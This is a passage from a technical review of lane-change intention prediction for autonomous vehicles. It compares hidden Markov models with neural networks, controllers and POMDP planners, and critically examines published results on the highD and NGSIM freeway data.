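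This conversion is easy, but it assumes that lane-keeping cars in the test moved like lane-keeping cars in general. Fitting the correction to unselected driving would be safer, but it requires recordings long enough to contain many lane changes. Otherwise there is too little data to check whether cars given a 3% chance of changing lanes do so 3% of the time.

### Why a controller needs steady predictions

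Even a well-calibrated probability is hard to use if it jumps from frame to frame. Kılınç and colleagues measure this with the flip-rate, the share of frames in which the predicted manoeuvre differs from the previous frame's. At 25 frames per second, a flip-rate of 1% means one switch every four seconds. In the comparison described earlier, their filter lowered the flip-rate by about a third.

Braking and releasing each time the prediction switches is uncomfortable and achieves little, because half a second of braking at 2 m/s² takes off only 3.6 km/h. The driver behind sees the brake lights flicker, and the driver who might cut in can't tell whether the autonomous vehicle is making room. With a filter window of just 0.2 seconds, the HMM gave at least one second of sustained warning for many more lane changes than it did without filtering.

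The flip-rate can miss changes in the planner's action, however, because it counts only changes in the most likely manoeuvre. The planner in the example changes its action at 2.4% and 46%, so a probability that fluctuates between 2% and 3% would make it alternate between holding speed and easing off, with a flip-rate of zero. Engineers can prevent this by replacing the 2.4% threshold with two, so that the car eases off above 4%, for example, and goes back to holding speed only below 1.5%, though the car will then react slightly later.

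### A virtual car between two real ones

Zhang and colleagues connected their HMMs to a controller and measured the effect on collisions. The controller must follow the car ahead at a safe distance while another car in the next lane may cut in. It uses model predictive control, which means it calculates the best accelerations for the next two seconds, applies only the first, and repeats the calculation a tenth of a second later. The best accelerations keep the gap close to a desired distance and the speed close to that of the car ahead, without being strong or sudden.

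The prediction enters through a cut-in weight. As long as the likelihood ratio R between the lane-change and lane-keeping models is below the recognition threshold Rₜₕ, the weight is zero. Above it,

w = tanh(10 × (R − Rₜₕ) / (Rₘₐₓ − Rₜₕ))

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest ratio in the training data and tanh is a curve that climbs steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. The controller then follows a virtual car at position

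w × (position of the car that may cut in) + (1 − w) × (position of the car ahead)

and calculates the virtual car's speed in the same way. As the weight rises, the virtual car slides back from the real leader towards the car in the next lane. The controller can therefore slow down gradually instead of suddenly finding a new car in front when the other driver crosses the line.

The researchers replayed scenes from the two US freeways, with the simulated controller in place of the human driver whom the other car might cut in front of. They compared three versions:

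| Controller | Collisions, I-80 (122 scenes) | Average rate | Collisions, US-101 (170 scenes) | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 16 | 13.3% | 32 | 19.1% |
| HMM, target's own motion | 11 | 9.5% | 25 | 15.3% |
| HMM with neighbours | 5 | 4.3% | 13 | 8.1% |

The rates are averages over five parts of the data, so they differ slightly from the totals. In each of the ten parts, the full HMM version had no more collisions than the controller without prediction. Average speed fell by only 2% to 3%, so the improvement didn't come simply from driving slowly. Average acceleration fell by almost a fifth, which made the ride smoother.

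In one of the I-80 scenes, the benefit came from recognising a lane change earlier. The other car crossed the line at 7.3 seconds. The HMM that accounted for neighbouring vehicles recognised the lane change at 1.8 seconds, which left the controller 5.5 seconds to open a gap. The version that used only the car's own motion recognised it at 6.6 seconds, which left 0.7 seconds.

The controller without prediction is a weak baseline, though, because it collides in more than one scene in eight, even in the slow traffic on I-80. Its braking limit is 4 m/s², well below what a car can do in an emergency, and a vehicle that can't brake hard benefits more from an early warning. The test shows that the predictions carried useful information, but it doesn't measure how many collisions they would prevent in a car with an emergency braking system.

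### What the weight means

The formula does not make the weight a probability, although Zhang and colleagues call it one. It leaves out how rare lane changes are, and it depends on the single most extreme ratio in the training data. In the simple models from earlier, each drift multiplies the likelihood ratio by seven. If the most extreme training sequence had nine drifts in a row, a car with seven would get a weight of about 0.2. Yet if one case in a hundred is a lane change, Bayes' rule gives that car a lane-change probability above 99.9%. Below the threshold, the weight is zero even if a cut-in is quite possible. The researchers chose the tanh curve because it fitted the ratios in their training data, not because they had checked it against how often cars cut in.

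Averaging would still be a problem even with better calibration. Suppose the car in the next lane is 10 metres ahead, the leader is 40 metres ahead and the weight is 0.5. The virtual car is then 25 metres ahead, where there is no car. If all the cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the paper's settings give a desired gap of 6 + 15 = 21 metres. The virtual gap is four metres longer than that, so the controller doesn't slow the vehicle, although there may be an even chance that the real gap will soon be 10 metres.

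The cost function is partly responsible. It squares the difference between the actual and desired gap, so a gap 19 metres too long counts as about three times as bad as one 11 metres too short. With squared costs, following the average position gives the same acceleration as averaging the costs of the two outcomes. In reality, a gap that is too short is worse because it can lead to a crash, whereas one that is too long only causes a slight delay. Once the costs reflect this, the planner has to evaluate the two outcomes separately. The controller's minimum gap has the same weakness, because it applies only to the virtual car.

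Lu and colleagues keep the outcomes separate in their merging controller. Their HMMs estimate the probability that a human driver is following the system's advice. The controller calculates one cost for a driver who follows the advice and another for a driver who doesn't, weights each by its probability and minimises the sum. The accelerations and advice it chooses must also satisfy the constraints in both cases. This is the expected-cost calculation from the start of the section, applied to a whole sequence of actions. The probabilities come from normalised likelihoods, so they would need checking too.

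### Plans that branch

A planner can choose a first move that is acceptable under all of the other driver's likely intentions, then decide the rest once that driver's movements have made the intention clearer. *CoPlanner* (2025) formalises this as a plan whose first segment is the same for every possible future. After a set branching time, each future has its own continuation.

In an example from *CogDrive* (2025), an autonomous vehicle moving at 3.2 m/s meets an oncoming car moving at 2.8 m/s at an urban intersection. The other driver might hold speed, yield or accelerate, so the autonomous vehicle first slows gently, at 0.9 m/s². When the evidence suggests that the other driver is yielding, the autonomous vehicle accelerates at 0.7 m/s² and crosses. If it had treated the most likely intention as certain, it would have had to commit before it had that evidence.

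*Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (2020) uses the same three intentions as many highway studies, which are keeping the lane, changing left and changing right. The planner simulates its candidate plans under different combinations of intentions and weights the results by how probable each combination is. A simple set of rules supplies these probabilities, but an HMM could supply them instead, since its output has the required form.

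The general framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It takes the parts of an HMM (hidden states, transition probabilities and an emission model) and adds actions, which can affect the transitions, and rewards. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The probabilities of the hidden states are called the belief, and the planner updates them with Bayes' rule after every measurement, as the forward algorithm does. The aim is to find the rule for choosing actions from beliefs that gives the highest expected total reward:

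V(b) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | b ]

Here b is the present belief, γ the discount factor, and R the reward for action a when the state changes from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Because the sum runs over future steps, it accounts for what the vehicle will learn. Slowing down for a second can be worth more than its immediate reward if the other driver's intention will be much clearer by then.

Finding the exact solution is impractical for all but small problems, so planners search only part of the tree of possible actions and measurements.

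### Three lane changes in a kilometre

*Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) examines how much this extra calculation helps. In its simulation, an autonomous car has to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 metres. The hidden states are the other drivers' habits rather than their next manoeuvres. These habits include how fast they like to drive, how close they follow, how hard they brake and how much they consider others when changing lane. A timid driver, for example, keeps a time gap of two seconds to the car ahead, and an aggressive one keeps one second.

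The researchers compared five planners:

- One assumed that every driver was normal.
- One treated differences between drivers as random noise, as if each driver's habits changed at every step.
- One estimated each driver's habits from their movements, then planned as if the average estimate were certain.
- One considered the whole range of estimates but assumed that all uncertainty would disappear after the next step.
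- One, an approximate POMDP solver called POMCPOW, carried the uncertainty further into the future.

They ran 5,000 simulations for each planner at each of several trade-offs between safety and success. A run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or dropped below 15 m/s.

Compared with the first two planners, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by 50%. The planner that assumed normal drivers often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe situations. The one that treated habits as noise was safe but never succeeded in more than 80% of runs. Planning with the average estimate usually improved on both but was still overconfident because, as with the virtual car, the planner treated an average of several possibilities as a fact.

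How much the full calculation helped depended on how strongly drivers' habits were correlated. When fast drivers also always followed closely and braked hard, a planner could infer all of a driver's habits from a few observations, and the last three planners did almost as well as one with perfect knowledge. When the habits were unrelated, POMCPOW had a clear advantage. If real drivers' habits are strongly correlated, a simple planner with good estimates may be enough.

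These results come from simulated drivers who followed the same formulas that the planner used to predict them. In tests of planners with wrong assumptions about how driving habits go together, performance declined gradually. But the drivers in those tests still followed the formulas, and the simulation was designed to rule out collisions. The results show the value of planning with uncertainty when the model of the drivers is roughly right, and that condition is the hardest part to establish on a real road.

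### Drivers who respond

Zhang and colleagues assume that every other car in the replayed freeway scenes follows its recorded path whatever the simulated vehicle does. This assumption can bias the collision rates in either direction. A real driver who saw the gap closing might wait, which would prevent some of the simulated collisions. But a real driver might take a gap that the autonomous vehicle opened by slowing down, which could cause collisions that the simulation misses.

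In the second case, a false alarm can cause a real cut-in. The HMM wrongly predicts one, the vehicle slows down, and the larger gap leads a driver who had been staying in lane to move over. The HMM with neighbours could even reinforce its own prediction, because one of its measurements is the distance between the target and the vehicle it might cut in front of. In the recordings, a human drove that vehicle and may have been making room for a driver who was about to change lane. On the road, the autonomous vehicle would make the room, and the growing gap could further raise the HMM's predicted probability of a cut-in.

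*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes passive planning, which takes predictions of other drivers as given, from active planning, in which those predictions depend on the vehicle's own action. The difference can change a decision. Suppose the predicted probability of a cut-in is 3%. With the costs given earlier, easing off has an expected cost of 2.5 and holding speed has an expected cost of 3, so a passive planner eases off. But if easing off raises the probability to 15%, its expected cost is 4.7, so an active planner holds speed.

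A standard HMM can't supply the two probabilities because it doesn't include the autonomous vehicle's action. An input-output HMM could include the action as another traffic measurement that affects the transitions, but its effect is hard to learn from recordings. Recorded drivers slow down for reasons of their own, often because they have noticed that someone wants to cut in. The model might then learn that slowing down causes cut-ins even where it was a response to them. Experiments in which the vehicle sometimes slows down and sometimes doesn't, in similar situations, would show how much slowing down itself affects cut-ins.

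### Do people drive differently near autonomous vehicles?

Both NGSIM and highD record human drivers among other human drivers. If people drive differently around autonomous vehicles, a model trained on these recordings will be wrong even about drivers it would otherwise predict well.

Several studies suggest that people drive differently around autonomous vehicles. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews a field experiment in which participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an autonomous vehicle. The experimenters thought people were exploiting its defensive driving. An analysis of Waymo's recordings also found shorter time gaps behind autonomous vehicles, along with less steady driving. The same review includes a game-theoretic argument that this behavior will spread, because if a vehicle always yields, other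 drivers do best by taking the gap.

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes weaknesses in the evidence. Some researchers argue that people respond to how much they trust the technology, not to how the vehicle drives. Others point out that data collected by autonomous vehicles may be a biased sample, and that the drivers who follow one may differ from other drivers. The vehicles also drive differently from people, so a short gap behind one may be a normal response to its speed and braking. In a field experiment cited in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, drivers followed an autonomous vehicle differently only when they could recognise it as one. This suggests that drivers' expectations affect their behaviour, at least when following.

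Averages can also mislead when the mix of vehicles changes. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, separates changes in how people follow a given type of vehicle from changes in which vehicles they follow. Suppose drivers keep 2 seconds behind ordinary trucks and 1.5 seconds behind automated ones. If the share of automated trucks rises from 20% to 60%, the average gap falls from 1.9 to 1.7 seconds although nobody has changed their habits. An HMM can account for a change in the mix by using separate probabilities for each type of vehicle, but a change in habits makes the old probabilities out of date.

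Small changes in drivers' behaviour could alter a plan. In the earlier blocked-lane example, the next lane was blocked for only 2% of drivers who intended to change lanes, and a drift towards a blocked lane left the probability of a lane change at about 2%. Suppose "blocked" means that the gap in front of the autonomous vehicle is too short for most people, and that drivers are bolder with such vehicles, so the lane is blocked for 10% of those who intend to change. The same drift then gives a probability of 8%. With the costs used in this section, the planner should ease off, but if it relied on a model trained on human traffic, it would hold its speed.

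### Predicting who will make room

When an autonomous vehicle needs to change lanes, the most important intention to predict is whether the driver behind the gap will let it in. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give that driver a cooperation score between 0 and 1 in *An Intention-Driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-Traffic Environments*. They first sort drivers into aggressive, normal and conservative groups by their speed and acceleration. One part of the score depends on the driver's style and own motion, and the other on the distances and relative speeds of the cars. A neural network adjusts the weight of each part from moment to moment. Conservative drivers received higher scores than aggressive ones.

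The system also predicts the path of the car behind the gap and plans the lane change around it. In scenes from I-80, 86.8% of the planned lane changes succeeded, compared with 83.8% without the driving styles and 78.1% when the prediction came from a standard car-following formula. The average lane change took 6.5 seconds, compared with 7.0 seconds using the formula.

The score is indirect evidence of cooperation, because nobody labelled which drivers had made room. The network learned the score from whether the car in front of each driver changed lane, while a penalty kept the score near 0.5. Qiu and colleagues also note that their system doesn't consider alternative responses, such as the other driver speeding up to close the gap. The surrounding cars again followed their recorded paths, so the driver behind the gap couldn't let the autonomous vehicle in or keep it out.

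## Hidden Markov models compared and combined with neural networks

Neural networks can predict a driver's intention from the same recorded positions and speeds as an HMM, but engineers specify less in advance. An HMM summarises past frames as one probability per manoeuvre and uses a fixed transition matrix to carry those probabilities forward to the next frame. A neural network learns from examples what information to keep from past frames and how to update it.

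### How the networks read a history

De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, compared three kinds of neural network on highD. Each network used one to three seconds of movement to predict whether a driver would change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right or stay in lane within a set time. The input for each frame was 36 numbers giving the forward and sideways position and speed of the target vehicle and up to eight neighbours.

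A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the frames in order, as the forward algorithm does. Its memory s is a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and at each frame it becomes

sₜ = fₜ × sₜ₋₁ + iₜ × cₜ

where c is new information, f sets how much of the old memory to keep, and i sets how much of the new information to add. The network computes all three from the current frame and its own previous output. It could therefore learn to remember a drift for longer when the next lane is free than when it is blocked, which an ordinary HMM's fixed transitions don't allow.

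A transformer receives all the frames at once. It scores how relevant each frame is to every other and converts each frame's scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three frames become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A transformer doesn't have to treat the frames as independent evidence, so it can learn that 25 nearly identical frames provide little more evidence than one.

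The transformer was the most accurate in most settings, but a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis, came close. The LSTM did worst, but its layers had only one or two units each, according to the paper, so this was hardly a fair test of LSTMs.

Other networks predict whole trajectories. Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, represent up to six vehicles as points in a graph, and their network learns how much each vehicle affects the others. It also estimates each vehicle's intention and uses that to help forecast the vehicle's path over the next four seconds. On the I-80 recordings, the position error at the four-second horizon was 1.3 metres, against 5.0 metres when assuming constant velocity. During training, the researchers also penalised forecasts that brought two cars too close together, as when both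 move into the same gap. Even so, in 8.7% of the I-80 scenes, at least two predicted paths came within two metres of each other.

Asamoah and colleagues also added the parts of their network one at a time. They measured the effect with F1, which combines precision and recall for one manoeuvre:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the two US freeways, macro F1 (the mean F1 score across the three manoeuvres) was 62% with the target's own motion alone, 68% with its neighbours added and 75% with the graph. It rose to 80% when the researchers supplied gaps, relative speeds and times to collision directly, and the complete network reached 91%. Networks can therefore also benefit from quantities chosen by engineers. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) provides further evidence. Its combination of hand-designed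 measures and learned patterns did better than boosted trees, an LSTM or a transformer alone, especially near ramps and at longer horizons.

### A transformer and an HMM on the same highways

Kılınç and colleagues compared both versions of their HMM with the best transformer from the highD study. The table gives the accuracy when half the test cases are lane changes:

| Horizon | HMM with Gaussian mixtures | HMM with gradient boosting | Transformer |
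|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 96.6% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| 4 s | 91.7% | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| 5 s | 80.0% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 80.6% | 89.2% | 83.9% |

The HMM with Gaussian mixtures performed as well as the transformer at prediction horizons up to four seconds, but worse at longer ones. The version with gradient boosting outperformed the transformer at every horizon.

However, Kılınç and colleagues took the transformer's scores from the earlier paper rather than running the model themselves. They imitated that paper's method of choosing test cases but had no access to the code, so the two test sets probably differed. The transformer's scores come from 3,365 cases at three seconds and 1,971 at six, whereas the HMM tests usually used about 480 cases each. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 5.3 points, but differences in how the cases were chosen could.

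The transformer scores in the table are for two seconds of observed movement. With one second, the transformer scored 85.2% at the six-second horizon, which narrows the gap to four points.

Most of the lead over the transformer probably comes from gradient boosting rather than the HMM. The same boosted trees performed about as well without the HMM's filter, which mainly made the predictions steadier. A version that received several frames at once was sometimes more accurate. Kılınç and colleagues say that their method does not beat the state of the art in general.

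In *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that boosted trees predicted lane changes better than an LSTM. They built some traffic knowledge into the trees, for example by requiring the predicted probability of a lane change to rise with the number of safe gaps.

De Cristofaro and colleagues trained their transformer on only about 5,900 sequences for the six-second horizon. Large networks usually gain more from additional data than trees do, so the ranking might be different for a company with millions of recorded lane changes.

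### A neural network inside a relative of the HMM

*DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from an interacting multiple model (IMM), which runs one motion filter for each manoeuvre. Each filter predicts the car's next position and speed if the driver is carrying out that manoeuvre. The closer the prediction is to the next measurement, the higher the manoeuvre's likelihood. The IMM then combines the likelihoods with a transition matrix, as an HMM does.

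Each filter in an IMM predicts the next measurement from the earlier ones, whereas an ordinary HMM treats successive measurements as independent once the manoeuvre is fixed. But an ordinary IMM has a fixed transition matrix, and its filters use only the target's own motion.

Byun and Kong added a small neural network that adjusts both the transitions and the likelihoods. It receives 186 numbers describing the target, its neighbours, the lanes and the last second of movement. For each possible transition it produces a correction Δ between −3 and 3, which changes the transition probability as follows:

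new a(i→j) ∝ a(i→j) × exp(1.5 × Δᵢⱼ)

The model then rescales the new probabilities out of each state to add up to 1. Suppose the original chances of going from "keep" to "keep", "left" and "right" are 98%, 1% and 1%. The largest correction multiplies the chance of "left" by about 90, which makes it 48% after rescaling. If the network also reduces the chance of "keep" as far as it can, "left" rises to 98%. Separate corrections can change the relative likelihood of two manoeuvres by a factor of up to 55 in one step.

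The researchers tested the system exactly one, two and three seconds before cars crossed the lane line. They split highD by recording, using 43 recordings for training, 5 for validation and 12 for testing, so no test car had driven alongside a training car. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMM without the network | 0.534 | 0.543 | 0.449 | 0.508 |
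| Network corrects transitions only | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.843 | 0.913 |
| Network corrects likelihoods only | 0.960 | 0.950 | 0.877 | 0.929 |
| Network corrects both | 0.973 | 0.957 | 0.880 | 0.937 |
| Time-weighted HMM | 0.728 | 0.774 | 0.598 | 0.700 |
| Method of Shi and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.879 | 0.938 |

The network improved the results greatly, and correcting either part alone gave most of the benefit. Byun and Kong tested the IMM without the network, but they did not test the network as a classifier on its own, so their experiment doesn't show how much the IMM contributes. The corrections are so large that the network might account for nearly all of the performance. The method of Shi and colleagues, which has no IMM, did equally well on average.

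The network's input also indicates whether the horizon is one, two or three seconds. On the road, the time until another car crosses the line is unknown. The vehicle could run the network once for each horizon, but would then need a rule for combining the predictions.

### How the time-weighted HMM scored 0.70

The HMM in this comparison comes from *Driving Intention Recognition of Surrounding Vehicles*, by Liu, Qu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied the Beijing flyover. They trained one HMM per manoeuvre and gave recent frames more weight. In their own tests on highD, the method recognised 94.9% of left lane changes and 93.4% of right lane changes, compared with 94.5% and 88.0% for a recurrent network. It also recognised lane changes earlier, on average 4.1 seconds before the vehicle crossed the lane line, compared with 3.5 seconds for the network.

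Byun and Kong don't explain how they obtained the HMM's much lower score, including which measurements the model received and how it was tuned. The 2023 paper gives no F1 at fixed times, so Byun and Kong presumably rebuilt the model and ran it themselves. They seem to have done the same with the method of Shi and colleagues, whose paper gives different highD scores (93.6%, 91.3% and 87.6%).

The HMM scored lower one second before the crossing than two seconds before, although the car's sideways movement is normally clearer closer to the crossing. This suggests that the model may have been a poor fit for the test, so 0.70 is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned HMM would do.

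The original results may be too favourable, however. Liu, Qu and colleagues tested accuracy only on lane changes, so their test gives no false positive rate. The average warning of 4.1 seconds was also longer than the lane changes, which took around three seconds from the car's last straight heading to the crossing. The HMM must therefore often have predicted a change while the car was still going straight. It may have based these predictions on the surrounding traffic, which was part of its input, or it may have predicted lane changes too often. If it predicted them too often, a test that includes lane-keeping drivers would lower its score.

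### Why the studies give such different pictures

The emission model explains part of the difference. Kılınç and colleagues' best HMM uses a classifier trained to distinguish the three intentions. The time-weighted HMM describes its measurements with bell curves, and the plain IMM relies on how well three motion filters fit the car's path. In both studies, accuracy rose when the researchers kept the step-by-step update but used a trained model to replace or correct the likelihoods. The form of the emission model therefore seems to matter more than whether the system counts as an HMM.

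The tests also differed in how far ahead the models had to predict. At a three-second horizon, the comparison with the transformer tested predictions made at random moments before the crossing, 1.5 seconds ahead on average. Byun and Kong's hardest test always required predictions three seconds ahead. De Cristofaro and colleagues found that their transformer began to make more mistakes at two to three seconds before the crossing, whichever horizon they had trained it on.

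The mix of manoeuvres can change the score even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might recognise 95% of the lane changes in each direction and classify the rest as lane keeping. It might also misclassify 1% of lane-keeping cases as left changes and another 1% as right changes.

| Test set | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases of each manoeuvre | 96% | 0.96 |
| 10,000 lane-keeping cases and 100 changes each way | 98% | 0.76 |

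In the second test, false alarms outnumber correct announcements, which lowers F1 sharply but hardly affects accuracy. Shi and colleagues' results show a smaller version of the same effect. Their accuracy on highD one second ahead was 99.8%, but their macro F1 was 93.6%. Byun and Kong don't state the mix of classes in their test set, so readers can't convert their F1 scores to accuracy to compare them with the other study.

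Finally, researchers usually put more work into their own model than into the ones they compare it with. Kılınç and colleagues developed their HMM but copied the transformer's scores, and Byun and Kong developed their network but don't say how they tuned the HMM.

Asamoah and colleagues took more care over this. They tested every method on the same held-out scenes, retrained published models with their authors' recommended settings, and tuned the ones they had to rebuild on separate validation data. One of the methods combined an HMM with a support vector machine. Three seconds before the start of a lane change, the macro F1 scores on highD were:

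| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| HMM with support vector machine | 80.0% |
| LSTM | 81.2% |
| Dual transformer | 87.8% |
| Graph network of Asamoah and colleagues | 91.8% |

The HMM hybrid did slightly worse than the LSTM on highD and I-80 and slightly better on US-101. The newer networks did much better than both. This comparison is probably the best evidence that a good neural network can outperform a traditional HMM, although the researchers' own model again did best. The study did not include an HMM with boosted trees as its emission model.

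### Speed and training data

Kılınç and colleagues timed their models on a laptop:

| Model | Training | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| HMM with Gaussian mixtures | 0.40 s | 5.5 microseconds |
| HMM with gradient boosting | 1.63 s | 17 microseconds |
| Gradient boosting on several frames, no HMM | 1.43 s | 29 microseconds |

At 25 frames per second, the vehicle has 40 milliseconds per frame, enough for the boosted HMM to make more than 2,000 predictions. The boosted trees are also fast without an HMM, and the researchers did not time a neural network. Some networks are also small. If Byun and Kong's has a single layer before its outputs, that layer needs only about 12,000 multiplications. A prediction that took a few milliseconds would still arrive in time, so a difference in speed would matter mainly on very cheap hardware or when the vehicle has to track many cars.

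Fast training is more useful, because engineers can retrain the model for each new road or test many versions in an afternoon.

The claim that HMMs need little data is plausible but largely untested. With 16 measurements, the three-state HMM with Gaussian mixtures has about 1,400 parameters, whereas the transformer has roughly 100,000. But the more accurate HMM can be much larger, because its emission model can contain up to 1,200 trees with up to 31 leaves each. Testing the claim would require training an HMM and a neural network on steadily smaller shares of the same recordings, which none of these comparisons did.

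### Has inspection found any faults?

In an HMM with simple emissions, an engineer can trace every change in a probability, as in the earlier example of three drifts and a pause. Kılınç and colleagues count this kind of transparency among their method's advantages and say that it works without a black-box model. That is true of the transition step, but with gradient boosting the likelihoods come from hundreds of trees, and it is hard to tell why they favour "left".

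Liu, Qu and colleagues used the structure of their HMM to find out why it was slow to recognise lane changes. It gave every frame in a two-second window the same weight, so when a lane change began, most of the window still showed lane keeping. They corrected this by multiplying each frame's log-likelihood by 0.93 once for every frame that followed it, so that a frame from one second ago counted for 16% as much as the latest. The recognition rate rose by three percentage points for left changes and about four for right changes, and the HMM recognised lane changes 0.3 seconds earlier on average.

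This was a design fault, which the researchers could find from the formula. Finding it is weaker evidence that inspection would help an engineer explain a particular wrong prediction after a near miss. Byun and Kong trace one lane change to the right through their system, from the car's sideways speed and the gap beside it to the network's corrections and the final probability. But that prediction was correct, and the trace doesn't explain why the network produced those corrections.

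Engineers can also find faults without looking inside a model. Asamoah and colleagues examined their network's wrong predictions and found that it sometimes classified a small drift as the start of a lane change, but they could not tell which part of the network to correct.

An HMM's probabilities aren't necessarily more trustworthy than a neural network's. Kılınç and colleagues cite a neural motion predictor with an expected calibration error of 0.043 before correction and 0.038 after. Their boosted HMM had an error of 0.056 before correction and 0.022 after. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show which model is better, but they show that a neural network can be reasonably well calibrated.

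### What developers say about deployed vehicles

Companies that operate autonomous vehicles reveal little about the prediction software on board. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, summarise what several of them have made public:

- Tesla uses an end-to-end deep-learning model that forecasts trajectories from camera images.
- Waymo has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Its research group published MultiPath++, a neural network that predicts several possible trajectories.
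- Aurora, which develops autonomous lorries, detects objects and forecasts their paths jointly, and combines learned methods with rules that keep the forecasts consistent with how people are supposed to drive.

The review also covers two open-source driving platforms, Apollo and Autoware. Apollo has different predictors for cars that follow a single lane, cars that may move through a sequence of lanes, and objects that don't follow lanes. Its later versions add more advanced models. Autoware has no integrated prediction module.

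None of these descriptions mentions an HMM, but this is only weak evidence that no deployed vehicle uses one. According to the review, it is hard to determine which algorithms run in real operation. A company's published research may differ from the software in its cars, and a public summary could omit a small HMM within a larger system.
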